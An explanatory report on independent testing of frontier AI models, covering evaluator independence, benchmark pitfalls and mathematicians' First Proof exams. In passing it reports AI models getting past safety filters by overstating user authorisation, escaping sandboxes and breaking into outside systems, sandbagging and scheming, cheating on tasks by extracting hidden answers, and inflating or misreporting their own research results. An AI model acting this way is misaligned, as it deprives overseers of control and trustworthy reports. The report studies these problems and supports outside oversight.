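# Independent Scientific Evaluation of Frontier AI Models, and How Developers and Research Communities Could Work Together

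## What is independent evaluation of a frontier model?

Independent evaluation of a frontier AI model means testing by people who are outside the company that trained it and who control their own conclusions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Only a few companies, called developers or labs, train such models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot examine a new model until its developer allows it, so most of what the public knows about the model comes from the company that sells it.

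Governments and safety researchers want to know, before a model is released, whether it could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Scientists want to know what it can do in their own fields. Their interest grew sharply in 2026, when unreleased models solved many open problems in mathematics.

### From training to release

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are one model with two sets of safeguards. Its development shows where outside evaluators might be involved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company trained the model on internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Post-training then turned it into an assistant with the values that Anthropic sets out in a document it calls a constitution. Along the way, Anthropic saved versions of the model (usually called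 checkpoints, though Anthropic calls them snapshots). It also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

An outside evaluator could start by testing early checkpoints. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in September 2026 that testing the final checkpoint is too late. It cited a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which the problem arose much earlier in development.

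A developer's staff usually work with a model before anyone else can. An unreleased model is one that the developer uses internally but has not made available to the public. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from such a model even if the company never releases it. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Outsiders can examine this internal use only if the developer shares its records.

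Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model before the public can use it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It also gave outside evaluators several versions of the model, some with and some without the training to refuse harmful requests. Their results informed Anthropic's decision to launch. One outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment used for testing, and read files outside it.

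The developer releases the model with a system card, a report on how it trained and tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's card for this model is more than 200 pages long and includes outsiders' findings, but Anthropic wrote it.

Developers can release models in stages. Anyone may use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 only to "trusted partners", R&D World reported. Once a model is on general sale, any customer can test it without special permission, but the product keeps changing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the UK government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, recommends new tests whenever a developer adds tools such as web search or others find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

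### How testers arrive at a score

Many tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare models. The company Scale AI built one called DualChem with the US government's evaluation centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds.

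Figures like these are misleading if the test questions or answers were in a model's training data. This problem, called contamination, lets a model repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. Scale therefore withheld its questions. Withheld questions can still leak once a tester sends them to a developer's servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists "zero-data retention", under which the company keeps nothing that testers send, among the terms the company offers where an evaluation needs them.

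A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts. R&D World reported that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that delegates parts of the work to subagents. The older GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0. Changing the harness therefore added about four times as many points as changing the model.

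Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools and computing time. The AI Security Institute also trained models further on the kind of task being tested and tried to break their safeguards, but wrote that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much as a determined user might. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Testers can also overestimate a model's ability if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute used separate sets of tasks for refining prompts and for scoring.

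Some models sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly when they detect a test, which makes them harder to evaluate. Several organisations that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. OpenAI says this access exposed cases of sandbagging and scheming that testers might have missed from the answers alone.

### Danger and scientific ability

Testers who evaluate a model for danger start with a way it could contribute to harm. The AI Security Institute reasoned that if the worry is an amateur with a chemistry question, the test prompts should read like an amateur's. Testers then compare the result with a threshold, ideally one they set in advance. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the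 higher one if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

An evaluation for science tests what a researcher could accomplish with the model. The same system card includes scores for mathematics, protein design and organic chemistry, mostly as comparisons with other models.

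The two purposes call for different tests because the most serious mistakes are different for each. Someone looking for danger most wants to avoid false reassurance, so it makes sense to remove the safeguards and search for the most the model can do. One working recipe for a weapon among a hundred failures would be alarming. But a mathematician who got one correct proof among a hundred plausible wrong ones would need days to check them. Scientists therefore need to know how often a model is right, how hard its errors are to spot, and whether an answer is new or was already in the training data.

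In biology, the purposes are hard to separate. Anthropic's tests for the higher weapons threshold include designing RNA sequences and a prediction task about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. A laboratory looking for a treatment would also want a model that scores high on both.

### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Its funding comes from donations, including some from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 are labeled "Partnership". The other three had no company involvement. They cover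 the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR did not need a developer's permission to evaluate them.

Apollo Research used to be a nonprofit project too. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026), a company that may make a profit but also commits to a public purpose. It said a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its evaluations. It has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI agents, first for companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Its future customers may therefore include developers whose models it tests. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders, who may put its mission ahead of other considerations.

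Governments have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before and after release since it began work in November 2023, and it can use secret information about threats that a private group would not have. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Now named the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

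The public sees little of this American work. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, two former officials say the centre was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A government body can be independent of the companies it evaluates and still answer to politicians who have their own interest in the result.

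Working scientists also test models, sometimes at a developer's invitation. OpenAI asked a panel of biologists and other specialists to try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that would answer any request, and to rate how much the model would help a novice. Scientists sometimes set the test themselves, as mathematicians did in First Proof with questions from their own research.

### What "independent" can mean

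Whether an evaluation is independent depends on who chooses the test, who runs it, who pays for it and who decides what the public may read, and these are often different parties.

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, which anyone can download, by training it further. It designed and ran the experiments, and invited outsiders to criticise the method and results. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such work. The outsiders' criticism led to changes in the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected others. This was a useful check on OpenAI's work, but the outsiders did not choose or run the test.

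OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credit for using its models, though some decline payment. It says that payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator who accepts may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient evaluator. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an evaluator.

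Developers keep the most control over publication. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. They also treat everything an unreleased model produces as OpenAI's confidential information, including what the tester made or discovered with it. The restriction loosens once OpenAI has released that version to the public.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was independent in only some of these respects. METR ran the evaluation itself, using its own set of software tasks. It takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models. But it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it.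 Still, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The result shows why control over publication matters. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust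 and published all three, but a company could have published only the one that suited its launch.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research work, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. An evaluator that runs its own tests may still need the developer's evidence to interpret them, and may need the developer's goodwill for future evaluations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR acknowledged that it had tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the companies.

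### Safety testing and scientific use

A finding about danger also determines which scientists can use a model. Anthropic's conclusions about biological weapons led it to block some biology requests in the generally available version of its model, and biologists who want fewer restrictions must apply to the company for vetting. OpenAI began with a limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol as part of a US government access process, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users".

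Scientists would face much the same terms as evaluators. Under a contract like the one OpenAI has published, a mathematician who tried out an unreleased model would need the company's written consent to publish a proof the model produced. Mathematicians' dispute with AI companies in 2026 and safety evaluators' negotiations over testing are both about who may use and examine an unreleased model, and on what terms.

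## Why not rely on what developers report?

Developers publish a good deal about their own models, including embarrassing findings. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz credited them for this but wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered these incidents, reproduced them or checked the companies' accounts. The German research organisation Max-Planck-Gesellschaft likewise concluded in *Wer prüft, was KI wirklich kann?* that the abilities of frontier systems need independent verification.

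A reader can doubt a developer's report because the company profits from a good result, nobody else can repeat the work, the report may leave out failures, or the company may overlook the same problems in testing that it overlooked in training. Honesty largely addresses the concern about profit, but it does not let others repeat the work or reveal flaws the company has not noticed.

### Commercial interest

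A developer earns money from a launch and also decides whether the model is safe enough to launch. OpenAI was in this position with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not test the final version properly. Transformer called this a company "grading its own homework", but acknowledged that the safeguards might be perfectly good.

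A developer can benefit from either understating or overstating a model's dangers. Understating them can speed up a release, while overstating them can make the model seem more powerful and so attract customers and investors. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, a sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that the company was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Readers could correct for a consistent bias, but not when they do not know whether a report understates or overstates the danger.

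Still, a developer's interest in a result is a reason to check its claims, not evidence that they are false. Companies do publish findings that hurt them. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and made up research results, as Buntz reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026). The same concern about commercial interest applies to any evaluator whom a developer can easily reward or punish, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators have no uniform rules for dealing with the companies.

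### Results that nobody else can repeat

In most sciences, a reader who doubts an experiment can try to repeat it. Outsiders can't do that with a model that only its developer has, and even people with access may be testing different versions under the same name. For example, some commentators said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explained that this was roughly true of an early internal checkpoint. The version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

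Outside testing helped to settle the matter. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI noted that the April version completed one of these simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model completed it.

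Even an accurate score can mislead a reader who does not know how the developer counted successes. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review give a model one attempt at each task, but on one set of hacking challenges OpenAI counts a success if any of 12 attempts works, and Anthropic allows eight attempts on its benchmark of flawed financial contracts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Either number could be useful, since an attacker can often try again, but they measure different things. A developer can prevent this confusion by stating its method, but checking whether the method gives the stated result requires access to the model.

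### Successes without the failures

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved 100 open problems in mathematics. If the company tried 120 problems, the model solved 83% of them. If it tried 10,000, the model solved 1%. The 100 proofs are equally valid in both cases, but a mathematician who wants to use the model on their own problem can expect it to succeed only in the first.

Failures also take up experts' time. Suppose the model presents each failure as a finished proof, and an expert needs a day to find the mistake. If 100 of 120 attempts are correct, experts spend 20 days on wrong proofs, or a fifth of a day for each correct one. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, they spend 9,900 days, or 99 days for each correct one. The company's announcement could be identical in both cases.

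The mathematician Terence Tao described a case of selective reporting in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI had by then helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao said that in systematic studies an AI tool solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time, but the successes looked amazing on social media because people ran the tools on many problems and picked the winners. The solved problems were also unusual in that almost all of them had practically no literature, which suggests that few people had tried hard to solve them. Tao wanted standard sets of challenge problems so that mathematicians would not have to depend on companies that publish their successes but not their negative results.

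Models have improved enormously since then. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, along with many others, using an average budget of three hours of computing per question. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, the model solved 18% of them, and the rate was higher if it tried fewer. That is at least nine times the top of Tao's range. This reasoning works only if nobody chose the 500 problems after seeing the solutions, and it doesn't show how many attempts each problem took. No rate can be calculated for the "many others", because they came from no fixed list.

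A fixed list drawn up by someone else therefore removes much of the selection problem, as does a count of failures. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, has asked labs to report failed attempts. The Leiden Declaration, another response from mathematicians, warned about overstated claims. A company could meet AGMAI's request without an outside evaluator, but readers would then have to trust its count of failures, which is much harder to check than a proof.

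### A claim that was partly confirmed

Epoch AI had a similar problem with missing information when it examined Anthropic's statements about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced "a leap" in finding software weaknesses and in working out how to exploit them. An attacker needs both skills, and Epoch AI looked at them separately.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that this part of Anthropic's claim was right.

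It had no good benchmark for finding weaknesses on which scores could still rise much. It did have counts of the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations, which rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. People may have found more flaws because they had a better model, or because they were searching much harder. Anthropic had launched the model together with Project Glasswing, which offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credit for using it to secure their software. The counts cannot show which explanation is right, just as the number of problems solved does not show how many a company tried.

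Other evidence was mixed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. But the startup AISLE said that even some small models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

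Epoch AI did not run most of these tests. Several of the scores in its index came from the developers' own publications, including OpenAI's system cards. The review's analysis was independent but its data was only partly so, which made misleading comparisons easier to correct than false scores.

### Blind spots

A developer can publish every result it has and still be wrong about its model if its tests are poor. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explained why high benchmark scores may not carry over to real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the benchmark. The researchers gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff actually do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good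 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and found that neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Outsiders have blind spots too. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that, of eight benchmarks reviewed, Epoch AI had verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An outsider who reruns a flawed benchmark will get the same misleading answer as the developer. Better reasons to involve outsiders are that they can think of new ways to probe a model and bring specialist knowledge, as NPR reported. But NPR also quoted Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, as saying that it was very hard to make test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test, which is a problem for outsiders and developers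 alike.

### When the model writes the report

AI models now do much of the research inside the companies that build them, so a developer may be relying on a model's account of its own work. Epoch AI examined how reliable such an account is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The paper presented early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a new machine learning technique as good as one human researchers had recently published.

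The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Anthropic's Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper about it. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The researchers then compared any improvement with SDPO's.

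On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared results after similar training times and excluded improvements the task did not allow, the figure fell to 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the scores are normally distributed around the same average, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it, even though nothing has improved. Records of the models' reasoning showed that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned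 them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described the methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial version of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. No model matched the original paper, not even Fable 5 in a separate trial with access to the paper's text.

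This was a test of a single innovation, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies with unpublished papers, whose original authors rejected both of the agents' versions. The InnovationEval researchers caught the inflated results by going through each submission in detail. A careful developer could do the same, but an outside check also covers developers who are less careful or in a hurry.

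### What developers know that outsiders do not

Some facts about a model can come only from its developer, because an outsider with a benchmark could not measure them. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete real research tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

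Figures like these can also correct outside evaluations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's well-known chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and forecasts based on it, greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. Outside tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while work inside a company is messier. By his account, the developers gave a more modest picture of their products than the independent evaluators did. But Naam could use hardly any data from Anthropic, because it had not released figures of the same detail and quality. Readers learn only what a company has chosen to measure and publish. OpenAI itself says that labs should be required to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

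Developers have also disclosed failures that nobody else could have found, as Holz acknowledged, and have sometimes changed course because of them. OpenAI says that its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the Hugging Face incident in July.

Some of the developers' largest claims have held up completely. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They had a formalisation of the proof, which is a version written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the formalisation from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Checking such a proof doesn't require trusting Anthropic or having access to its model.

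Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for developers because a formal proof settles whether a theorem is true. But the proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had from people. Claims about safety are even harder to verify, because no one can prove that a model will behave well. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining the company's claim about how fast AI was accelerating its research. Even so, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind one of METR's main estimates from the public report.

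### When the developer is honest and right

An honest developer with an accurate report still has to persuade readers who cannot see inside the company. Suppose readers have learned to expect 70% of such announcements to hold up. If they cannot tell true announcements from false ones, they should be no more than 70% confident in a true one. Now suppose outsiders run a test that 90% of true claims and only 20% of false ones would pass. Readers can then be about 91% confident in a claim that passes (0.63 ÷ 0.69), which helps both the honest developer and anyone who has to act on the claim.

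The gain in confidence depends on the quality of the test, so even an evaluator entirely independent of the company can add almost nothing. If outsiders reuse the developer's benchmark, and its flaws would let 80% of false claims pass too, then passing raises confidence only from 70% to about 72%.

Outside evaluation can also make a true claim more useful. Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was a major advance in hacking, but a company with software to protect needs to know what kind of advance it was. If the model is much better at exploiting flaws, defenders have to repair known flaws faster. If it is only a little better at finding them, a company without access to Mythos Preview can still find many of its own flaws by spending more on the models it already has.

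## How do scientists test models themselves?

Scientists can check claims about a model's research ability by writing their own tests. In mathematics, the main example is First Proof, a series of exams that a group of university mathematicians began in February 2026. Daniel Spielman of Yale, a member of the group, complained that almost all papers about using language models came from the companies that make them. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he told Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Companies had been paying mathematicians about $5,000 for each test problem, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford turned down one such offer in April 2025 because he thought the effort should be independent and public.

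### The first batch

To test AI models, eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unfinished papers. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a theorem. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that models now search the literature so well that a correct answer to a published problem may show only that the model found it. The mathematicians therefore chose questions they had never posted online and had answered in about five pages or less. On 5 February they published the questions with encrypted answers, giving everyone about a week to try them before the answers came out. The project had no funding, and none of the eleven worked for an AI company.

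The organisers first gave the problems to the best public models of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, with one attempt each. The models wrote confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Even these two were less impressive than they looked, because a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed and the technique used for the tenth came from a source that neither model cited. Tamara Kolda, who contributed the tenth problem, suspected an existing source when she saw that both models had used the same technique, and she had to track it down herself (Kolda, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*). An archived website also held a sketch of a proof of the first problem, but the models could not fill in its gaps.

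During the week, amateurs and mathematicians built harnesses in which several public models corrected one another. They solved one more problem, bringing the public total to three. Using systems that nobody else had access to, OpenAI appeared to solve five problems and Google DeepMind six, although experts disagreed about one of the proofs from DeepMind's system, Aletheia. Together the two companies solved as many as eight, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

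The companies might have had better models, better harnesses or help from mathematicians, and the organisers could not tell which. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a hurried process with a model that was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts, which is itself a mathematical contribution because it takes skill to tell a correct proof from a plausible one. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers could not check this.

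The proofs were also hard to mark. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, told Scientific American that models would cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A reader who skims the routine parts, as experts do with a colleague's paper, will miss such errors. OpenAI first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, but withdrew it after the organisers published their commentary. The first batch had no formal grading, so the verdicts came from discussion on a message board.

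### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and took control of the whole process. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

Mathematicians prepared about 20 candidate problems, according to one of them (Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*). Each problem had to come with a proof of at most eight pages and a statement, written in advance, of what was new in the proof and how hard it was to find. An expert refereed each human proof. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026, and not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless its provider kept no data.

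The contributors then tried the candidates on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from existing literature. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers chose. This screening kept easy or already published questions out of the test, so a system would probably score higher on a random sample of the lemmas that come up in research. Plenty of those lemmas can be proved by an ordinary model in half an hour, and First Proof was designed to leave them out.

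The organisers ran every test themselves, because after February they wanted to know exactly what prompts each system received and whether a person had helped it. Each team handed over its code, and the organisers started it on a fresh rented server, gave it all ten problems and waited up to 24 hours without intervening. The systems could look things up online. Every team had to let the organisers publish its code, answers and logs.

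Thirty mathematicians then met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the answers. They did not know which system had written which answer, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each answer and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as correct. If a referee was unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves, and classed the revisions as minor if they would.

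| System | Built by | Main model | Correct out of 10 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | No added harness | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The four systems solved seven problems between them. Technical faults affected two of the systems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved the problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. The Princeton team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run.

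ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $23 for each correct proof, and ProofCouncil cost about $531. ProofCouncil's failed attempt at the fourth problem cost $951. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid said he worried that grant proposals might come to need large budgets for buying computing from technology companies.

The scores omit much of what the referees reported. Under the organisers' rules, a comprehensible and correct proof received at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Several solutions to the second problem therefore counted as correct even though they copied arguments from a paper by Richard Schwartz, the mathematician who set the problem. Some reused his terminology and even the labels in his proof, and two never cited the paper. On the fourth problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially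 the statement to be proved, but the paper contains no such theorem. But ProofCouncil solved the fifth problem, about a randomly fluctuating heat equation, by a different route from the problem's human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

Referees also noticed that the models wrote out routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A mathematician checking such a proof should start with the difficult steps that are explained most briefly, and look up any sources they cite.

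### Public or unreleased models

Moskowitz reported in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that First Proof's organisers turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, explained that a public service for mathematicians had to test models that mathematicians can use. The group had been more open to the idea earlier in the year. After the first batch, Abouzaid had said only that the organisers would need to run any non-public model themselves, because otherwise it would be unclear what they were testing.

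Testing public systems lets other people repeat the work. Anyone with enough money can run ProofCouncil's code on the same problems, look at where it fails and try to improve it. The results also help mathematicians decide what to buy. A score for an internal model would provide neither benefit, and the developer might later release something weaker or nothing.

The rule also prevented the organisers from testing Aletheia or the full version of Claude Mythos. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge who runs his own informal tests, said he would have liked to see the internal models included, to find out where the frontier was. In the first batch, public systems solved three problems in the same week that the companies' systems solved up to eight, so testing only public models would have shown less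 than half of what AI could apparently do, perhaps with some human help.

Mathematicians had little independent warning before OpenAI announced on 1 August that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with computer-checked proofs of all ten. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the problems. First Proof tested GPT-6 Astra in October, when the public could also use it. That was early enough to help someone choose a tool, but a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic in June would have wanted to know sooner.

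First Proof's organisers could in principle test both released and unreleased models, report the results separately, and repeat the test on whatever the company later releases. They would have to insist on publishing the logs, which a company may refuse because the logs would reveal how an unreleased model works. Safety evaluators often accept such secrecy because they are looking for dangers before the public is exposed to them, but First Proof would lose most of its value if other mathematicians could not inspect the results.

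### What ten problems can establish

ProofCouncil's six correct answers out of ten are weak evidence about its general ability. A system with a fixed 26% chance of solving any problem of this kind would still solve six or more out of ten about one time in 40, and a system with an 88% chance would solve six or fewer about as often. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 26% to 88%. A mathematician could not tell from the score whether ProofCouncil would fail on most of their lemmas or solve nearly all of them.

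Even this calculation treats the ten problems as a random sample, but the organisers chose them for balance across fields and difficulty after the screening described above.

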